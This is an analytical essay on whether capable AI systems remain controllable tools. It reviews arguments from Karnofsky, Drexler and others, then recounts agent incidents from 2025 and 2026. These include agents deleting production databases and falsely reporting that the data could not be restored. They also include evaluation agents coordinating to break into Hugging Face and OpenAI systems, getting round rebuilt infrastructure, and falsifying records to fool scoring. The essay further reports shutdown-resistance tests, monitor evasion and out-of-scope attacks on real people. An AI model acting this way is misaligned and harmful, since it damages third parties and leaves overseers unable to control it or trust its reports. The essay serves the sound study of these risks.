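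Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. Some people had told him that programmers would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals. He answered that greed would be leading such a programmer to ignore conventional wisdom about safety, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer fits a reckless individual better than a market in which ordinary customers prefer agents.

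Gwern also argues that acting makes a system a better learner, which matters for the controllability claim. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line from 0 to 1 where labels change from "false" to "true", to within a thousandth. If it receives labelled points at random, it needs roughly a thousand. If it can choose which points are labelled, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only ten. It gains the same skill from about a hundredth of the experience, so by Chollet's measure it is a far more efficient learner.

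If Gwern is right, people can't count on systems to stay poor learners as companies give them more freedom to act. But Gwern concedes that agents can need more data, because they have to learn how to use that freedom. The CoinRun agent acted constantly and still learned slowly. Gwern also warns that a tool can be very unsafe because it is "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use", so keeping a system passive doesn't remove the danger of poor adaptation.

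The economic prediction has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of AI, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agent-like because users want this and it makes business sense. Chollet thought AI would become dangerous only if someone deliberately added autonomy, and companies now do so as a product feature. The website also argues that training for effectiveness itself makes systems behave more like agents, so developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. Its evidence includes OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. The example is suggestive, but one case doesn't establish a general tendency.

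### Services instead of a single agent

K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that people could get the benefits of very capable AI without building a general agent. In his 2019 report, he argues that AI is valuable for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Many specialised systems could together provide these services, including developing new systems.

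Like Chollet, Drexler separates learning from competence. He points out that a company can release an AI system as a fixed product that acts without learning, and he thinks this helps people control it. But he also relies on people to give each system a task with limited scope and duration, and he holds that practically all useful tasks can have such limits.

Drexler discusses a problem from a paper by Nate Soares. If someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer, the instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody needs to hand the whole job to one system. Some systems could model cells and others could plan experiments or compare proposals, while people supervised the clinical trials, as the law already requires. He considers this oversight part of the task, not an obstacle to it.

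The programmer could divide her much smaller job in the same way. One system could diagnose the fault, a second with access only to the calculation could write a correction, and a fixed program could then run the original tests. The second system would be unable to delete tests or alter the program that runs them, but it could still add a special rule for the three parcels, because that only requires changing the calculation. She would therefore still have to read the correction or test it with other parcels.

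Drexler also argues that economic pressure to hand decisions to machines has limits. Competition pushes people to let machines make fast decisions, for instance in missile defence or financial trading. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer people several excellent options. Drexler therefore expects senior people to keep their authority. The software company that He et al. studied fits this pattern so far, since a person set its goal. But an instruction such as "double our output" leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out.

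Drexler saw no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that services working together might come to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He also described a task that no one should delegate, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning has free use of the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. The system might bet on a fall in share prices and then cause one by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

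Drexler and Gwern can both be right, because Drexler describes what people could do and Gwern describes what they will be tempted to do. Bengio (2025) tries to allow for both in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that aims at understanding instead of pursuing goals. It resembles Karnofsky's tool, but Bengio assumes that agents will exist and wants to use it to monitor them. His non-profit organisation, LawZero, is building such a system as a guardrail for agents, according to Fortune (2025). Canada and Germany granted LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*). It remains to be shown whether a non-agentic system can reliably judge a capable agent.

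### A kind of system or a way of using one?

Karnofsky wrote of running software in "tool mode", which suggests that the difference between a tool and an agent lies mainly in how people use a system. A programmer can ask a language model why her tests fail and then write the correction herself. She can also approve the model's proposed changes one at a time, or let it work overnight and look at the result in the morning. The model's weights and learning efficiency are the same in all three cases, but in the third she no longer decides on each change before it takes effect.

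A toaster is always a tool, because no way of using it would make it an agent. A flexible AI system is a tool only while it is used as one, and its operator can change how it is used. The controllability claim, that such a system will remain a tool because it learns poorly, therefore does not follow.

Training matters too, because it can shape a model's advice as well as its actions. If developers have trained a model on human approval, its advice may flatter the user even if it can only display text. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to mislead its user, but he had in mind software that computes a score and reports it. Leaving out reinforcement learning may not prevent agent-like behaviour. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

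A system can also affect the world only by giving advice. When enough drivers follow a navigation program, they change the traffic it reports on, and Gwern notes that people regularly accuse such programs of making congestion worse. Each driver can ignore the directions, but that doesn't give anyone control over the combined effect.

### Does it matter that a person chose the goal?

People who regard agents as tools can reply that the goal still comes from a person. In their view, the agent has no purposes of its own, and a long chain of actions serving someone's instruction is just a complicated way of following it. The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”?* asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs, at the level of the machine, from an agent programmed with the same goal, and this question seems to support their view.

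Perhaps an agent doesn't differ from a tool with an open-ended order. If so, a critic can equally well conclude that the tool is an agent. Setting the goal doesn't show how much control the operator has over what happens next.

The reply makes a good point about responsibility. If a courier company pays its drivers only for deliveries made within ten minutes, it shares the blame when they speed. Similarly, AI developers can't excuse themselves by saying the agent did it, and Bengio states that his talk of seeking and trying isn't meant to absolve them. But the courier company doesn't control how each driver takes a corner, and it can be responsible partly because it gave up that control.

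The reply fails as an argument about control because it treats any agent that serves the programmer's goal as a tool. That includes both the agent that corrects the calculation and the one that deletes the tests. But she directed only the first to do what it did, unless "directed" merely means that she didn't forbid it. In that case, an agent could do anything she had failed to think of and still count as being under her direction.

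Some of what a trained system pursues doesn't come from its operator. Neither the programmer using the system nor its developers asked for flattery, yet the training rewarded it. Arthur Samuel would have been right to trace the flattery back to something people put in, but those people weren't the ones using the system, and they didn't know they were doing it.

The programmer can write a better instruction, telling the agent to make the tests pass without changing them or adding special rules for particular parcels. This should help, since METR believes that a task's exact wording can influence how often models cheat. But the instruction won't rule out anything she hasn't thought of, such as using the colleague's password. She also can't assume that the agent will follow it, since METR's definition of cheating has to include strategies that a task disallows.

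## What did the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about control?

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was making an app with Replit's agent, which builds software from a description. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that nobody could restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back.

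Lemkin had given the agent very clear instructions, but he learned what it had done only afterwards. Its false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would not have tried the recovery that worked. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app could damage only the test database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

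Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an incident on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test copy of a system. The agent found a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the company's live data and recent backups.

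The AI agent that deleted PocketOS's production database had found an access key, and PocketOS hadn't realised how much that key allowed, according to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, which warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also attributes the failure to the agent's access to live systems. Restoring the business took 30 hours, and Railway's chief executive helped recover the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

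The agent finished deleting the volume in nine seconds, before anyone could stop it. Deleting a volume takes one familiar command, so the agent's stored skill was enough, and it didn't need to learn anything or outwit anyone. A slower learner with the same key could have done the same damage.

In a third case, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email after it had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. The agent then deleted much of her mail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports her explanation that her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the text the agent was working from, and her original instruction was lost. The toy inbox had been too small to reveal this problem.

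A careless contractor might also cause accidents like these. But if a tool does only what its operator directs, none of the three agents was behaving as a tool when it deleted the data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, was much larger. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can break into software. In each task, the agent must use a security flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

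Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and said that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. LeCun's remark that the agents did exactly what people had asked is therefore wrong about the methods they used.

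Many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

The agents held the discussion on an internal service meant for distributing software, which they had turned into a message board. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs to others. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved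 ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took login details and copied some private data.

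OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not make that check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had authorised anything.

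### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its systems, according to a reconstruction by Philipp Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible.

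On 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's security team received the alert that led it to them. By then the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including login details from its security monitoring tool.

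OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company mistook the activity for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If so, the mistake is understandable, because someone watching agents that were told to look for security flaws can't immediately tell whether they have chosen the wrong target.

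In early July, the agents used the internal service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, revoked the login details the agents had obtained and tightened access. This also wiped the message board. By 8 July, the date OpenAI's timeline gives for the rebuild, the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

This weakens the best remaining defence of the controllability claim, which is that a poor learner gets stuck when its operator changes the situation. OpenAI did change the situation, and the agents found another way almost at once. A defender can reply that the change wasn't aimed at the agents, because the people who handled the outage didn't know what the message board meant, but operators will often lack that kind of knowledge. The agents also had an advantage over a single slow learner, because when one of them found something that worked, it could post it for all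 the others.

The attack subsided partly because the agents ran out of time. Each had a limited budget for its task. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified. OpenAI began stopping the remaining evaluation runs only after the alert on 19 July.

The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but weren't confident that they would have. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had also falsified records to make a command or its result look different from the real one. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents always stated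 in their written reasoning that the purpose was to fool the scoring program. But human investigators have to use the same transcripts, so the agents were damaging a means of human oversight without aiming to.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, something similar happened to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for danger. The Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge for agents 122 times, using several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without the filters that normally block misuse.

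Some of these actions were attempts at social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access). According to the Institute's technical paper, quoted by Simon Willison, none of these attempts succeeded, and the Institute knows of no resulting harm. The paper dates the activity to 25–28 July. The Institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but the first actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

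The Institute isn't sure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it took them for part of the exercise, its behaviour would be less alarming morally, but the people it targeted would be no safer. That mistake would also mean the Institute couldn't rely on the agent to tell where the test ended.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison with a genie, which Arthur Samuel rejected, fits in one respect, because genies in folklore often grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

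### What companies disclosed later

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* summarises four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in evaluations it had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed, and a fourth broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

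In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) notes that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

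OpenAI then adopted rules for disclosing such events. It described six more incidents under those rules (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, it described another four. It rated two of these "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

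On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss rather than a loss-of-control incident. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in text an agent will read. If so, developers introduced one fault while correcting another, much as training a model on bad car maintenance advice changed its answers on other subjects.

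The total number of incidents is uncertain. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported incidents a day across the industry in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak in March. Reports can increase because people are paying more attention, so the rise is weak evidence that agents are behaving worse.

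### Were the agents rogue?

The philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and the Oxford student Nobel Suhendra think the agents in these incidents had not gone rogue. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI is supposed to have general intelligence, yet pursue a harmless request by any means, however ruinous. But a system with truly general intelligence, they say, would notice that the plan had become absurd and ask what the request meant, as a person would.

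Archer and Suhendra describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the preceding text began. People also do this when they carry out someone else's plan without thinking. But Archer and Suhendra hold that a language model, unlike a person, can't step back when the plan keeps failing. In their view, apparent rebellion shows the limits of the system's generality.

Much of the Hugging Face incident fits this description. The agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, on tasks that many of them believed were impossible. The agent that paused and then resumed at the word "GO" also behaved as though a line had been added to its story. The agents that refused fit less well. Archer and Suhendra could answer that those agents were extending a story about a scrupulous character, but an explanation that covers both refusing and joining in is hard to test.

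If Archer and Suhendra are right, these systems fit the controllability claim's description of skilled but unintelligent AI, because they have great skill but can't rethink a plan. It doesn't follow that they are controllable. A manager can expect a capable employee to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI found that its agents, by contrast, rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier things the longer they worked. On Archer and Suhendra's reading, then, the inability to rethink a plan was one of the reasons the operator lost control. They don't claim otherwise, and their essay says that AI systems still pose risks.

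The contradiction they see also disappears once we separate skill from intelligence, because a system can be very good at breaking into computers and still be very bad at judging whether it should.

Other writers also argue that such harm doesn't require a mind. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a column in TechCentral.ie, holds that AI can't decide anything because it has no mind. It describes the Hugging Face agents as a simulation of thought that met very poor security, but still calls the result "extremely bad". Bengio's account of goal-seeking without intent doesn't require a mind either, though he is far more worried about where it leads. People can therefore agree that these systems do damage nobody ordered, even if they disagree completely about what the systems are.

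### Was it plain negligence?

A third reading is that the people who ran the tests were at fault. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents and that commentators who wrote of AI civilisations were repeating the industry's advertising. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*.

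By its own account, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but didn't run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. PocketOS left a powerful key where an agent could access it, and Anthropic connected its tests to the internet by mistake.

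OpenAI intended these agents to work alone, so Higgins goes too far when he writes that they coordinated as the company had instructed them to. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate in some settings, which may explain the behaviour. Higgins is right that the independent investigation leaves a gap, because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Nobody outside the company has published a comparable study of those safeguards.

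The negligence reading explains why control failed, but it doesn't show that the operator had control. An operator can be to blame for losing control of an agent and still have lost it. The reading does support the claim that people could have controlled these agents with reasonable care. That may be true, but then control depends on the care people take, and the argument no longer relies on how poorly the agents learn. Negligence is also an incomplete explanation. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's report treats the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, since training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings.

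### What speaks for the claim

None of the operators had to fight its agents for the off switch. Once they understood what was happening, they ended it, usually quickly:

| Case | Time before the operator noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Longer than the nine seconds the deletion took | Nothing was left to stop |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Eight days after the agents entered its systems | OpenAI began stopping runs after the alert; Hugging Face had already cut off access |
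| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Up to three days | Staff contained the activity in about an hour |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 (as alleged by California) | Minutes | The run continued for another two hours until people stepped in |

The delay usually came before anyone noticed the problem, but the September case was an exception. California alleges that OpenAI had already strengthened its security and detected within minutes that an agent was using an outside chatbot, but that nothing stopped the run automatically. An agent can do a lot in two hours, even though that is a fast response for a company.

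The table also makes the operators look better at stopping agents than they are, because it can include only agents that somebody noticed. OpenAI took months to notice two incidents that it considered critical.

Defenders can also point out that the agents were pursuing a task, not rebelling. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since revised some of their assumptions about how well companies would control agents, also see little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. The Indian Express, which reports their view, suggests that the case for lost control would be stronger if agents pursued their own goals, resisted being stopped or repeatedly broke through controls.

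The incidents show little sign of the first two. The third did happen, since the agents got out again as soon as OpenAI had rebuilt its service, but the monitors were off, so OpenAI was hardly making a serious attempt to contain them. "Pursuing a task" also needs some qualification, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. No operator had set these aims, which grew out of the original task and spread from one agent to another.

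Informed people still disagree about how worrying this is. Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets. On the other hand, the agents were often clumsy. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and misunderstood how their work would be scored.

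That clumsiness didn't protect Hugging Face, but it left many traces that an attentive operator could have noticed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the burden of proof would have been on the people who let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

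## Are systems that learn more efficiently harder to control?

A system that breaks a rule often does so with skills it already has, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted a storage volume with one familiar command. Learning efficiency begins to matter when the operator responds by imposing an unfamiliar limit. According to the adaptation argument, a poor learner gets stuck at any such limit, while an efficient learner works out how it operates and finds a way round it.

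How much this helps the operator depends on how closely she watches. Suppose that she notices each failed try with probability q, and that a system fails n times before it succeeds. The chance that it gets through before she notices anything is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Poor learning protects an operator who watches the system and whose limits are new to it. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being noticed, an efficient learner that fails ten times before getting through has about a 90% chance of going unnoticed, while a poor learner that fails 300 times has about a 5% chance. If nobody is watching, both get through, although the poor learner takes longer. If training has already taught the system a way around the limits, it has no failures to notice, so its learning efficiency makes no difference.

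The best evidence that stronger learners cope with unfamiliar defences comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built with strong security and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models received a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the Institute had not seen on its earlier simulated networks.

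This supports only part of the adaptation argument. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, so nobody responded to what the models did. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the Institute intended. Sol may have failed because it knew less about computer security, not because it learned less efficiently. The Institute had told the models to break in, so the test measured whether they could do it, not whether they would disobey instructions.

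### When resistance pays

A system that can get around a limit may still respect it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's model of this choice, in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, interfere to make it less likely that somebody presses it, or try to press it itself. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, the agent will reliably interfere if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. Learning efficiency is not a variable in the theorem.

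Learning efficiency enters if interfering has a cost, such as time lost from the task. Let U be the value to the agent of carrying on, P the value of shutting down and c the cost of interfering. Interfering then pays if

(g − f) × (U − P) > c

Suppose that two agents have the same preferences, and that g is 0.9, U − P is 10 and c is 1. A poor learner that can lower the probability of a press only to 0.88 would gain 0.2, which is less than c, so it leaves the button alone. An efficient learner that can lower it to 0.3 would gain 6, which is more than c, so it interferes. If training makes an agent indifferent to shutdown, however, U − P is zero and the agent gains nothing by interfering, however well it learns. In this model, learning efficiency amplifies a tendency to resist but doesn't create one.

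An agent that prefers to carry on with its task won't necessarily resist being stopped either. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk than leave it, but he drops it when asked. Similarly, developers might train an agent to pursue its task until someone tells it to stop. The model describes such an agent badly if the request itself changes what the agent prefers.

### Learning from correction

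Efficient learning could make a system harder to contain but also easier to correct. As Chollet told Carroll, an efficient learner could apply one explanation to a whole category of errors.

OpenAI's tests are consistent with this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards of the public product, and Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI simulation, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. However, Astra searched for login details more often than Sol, and once changed a script to bypass a production safeguard.

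These results don't show that learning efficiency caused the improvement, because the two models also had different training. They don't show that Astra will behave as well in other settings either. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

An efficient learner can also learn the wrong lesson from a correction. If a reviewer rejects a shortcut, the rejection fits both "don't take shortcuts" and "don't take shortcuts that reviewers can see". A poor learner may pick up neither rule, but an efficient learner may pick up one of them after a few examples, and reviewers can't tell which from the behaviour they see. The CoinRun agent's training was ambiguous in the same way, because the coin was always next to the wall.

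OpenAI found that Astra can behave differently when it is trying to avoid a monitor, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

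### The shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, began publishing tests of whether models let an operator switch them off. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

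OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to Chollet's first benchmark, o3 scored 3.0%. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, a collection of benchmark results, lists 9.9% for GPT-5. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the benchmark's public competition reached 24% in 2025.

The high resistance rates are less alarming than they look, because the models had instructions to finish the problems but none to accept the shutdown. A person given the same instructions might also assume that the problems took priority. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers made clear that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, and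 to 2% when they told it that this instruction overrode all others.

Thorstad gives four reasons against drawing large conclusions from these results. Nothing harmful depended on whether a model stopped, and the evidence comes from one study of one task. Most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, so the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Clearer instructions also reduced resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind retested three leading models and eliminated resistance by explaining that the way to shut down was to keep calling for the next problem. Explaining that a more capable system would replace the models also eliminated it.

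Thorstad was assessing whether such tests support fears of an existential catastrophe, and his criticisms are strong on that question. They do less to defend the claim that poor learners do as their operators direct. The 2% rate for o3 is the most relevant figure here because its instructions were clear in those runs. If that rate carried over to ordinary use, an operator who shut down a thousand such agents would meet resistance from about twenty. But the tests also show that one sentence in a prompt could prevent most of o3's resistance, so they give reason for both worry and reassurance about a weak learner.

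A later study makes it less likely that the result was specific to one experiment. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses found that models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes cooperated to avoid being shut down, according to The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026).

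### Disobedience and ARC-AGI scores

The AI Security Institute put Astra and Sol through the same simulation, so they can be compared more closely than the models in the shutdown tests. In the simulation, which the institute reported on 28 September 2026, the models carried out a security test with a limited scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra used fake identities to deceive developers and added malicious code to open-source projects. All of this happened inside the simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

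Their scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also far apart. This benchmark, which appeared in March 2026, consists of short games without instructions, so the player has to find out both the rules and the goal. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to a model and determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

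Both of these harnesses left out OpenAI's features for preserving a model's reasoning, so the comparison is reasonable even if ARC Prize changed some details between July and September. A more striking comparison, 99.9% against 7.8%, spread after Astra's release, but the two figures come from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

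The Institute had also measured cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations in July. It counted a model as cheating if, to reach its goal, the model did something that the instructions clearly ruled out or that fell outside the task's scope, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The table combines these tests with those by Palisade and OpenAI. The cheating rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and the models' benchmark scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

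| Model | ARC-AGI score | Test of obedience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.0% (ARC-AGI-2) | Palisade: shutdown, no order to comply | Resisted in 88–95% of runs (range for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) |
| o3 | 3.0% (ARC-AGI-2) | Palisade: shutdown, ordered to comply | Resisted in 2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% (ARC-AGI-2) | Palisade: shutdown, ordered to comply | Resisted in 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: cybersecurity tasks | Tried to cheat in 9.1% |
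| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: cybersecurity tasks | Tried to cheat in 11.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: September simulation | Completed an out-of-scope attack in 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: cybersecurity tasks | Tried to cheat in 12.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: September simulation | Completed an out-of-scope attack in 6.3% |
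| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (ARC-AGI-3) | OpenAI: difficult or impossible tasks | Went beyond the target in 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (ARC-AGI-3) | AI Security Institute: September simulation | Completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (ARC-AGI-3) | OpenAI: difficult or impossible tasks | Went beyond the target in 0% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 aren't comparable, so o3's 3.0% doesn't make it a better learner than GPT-5.5.

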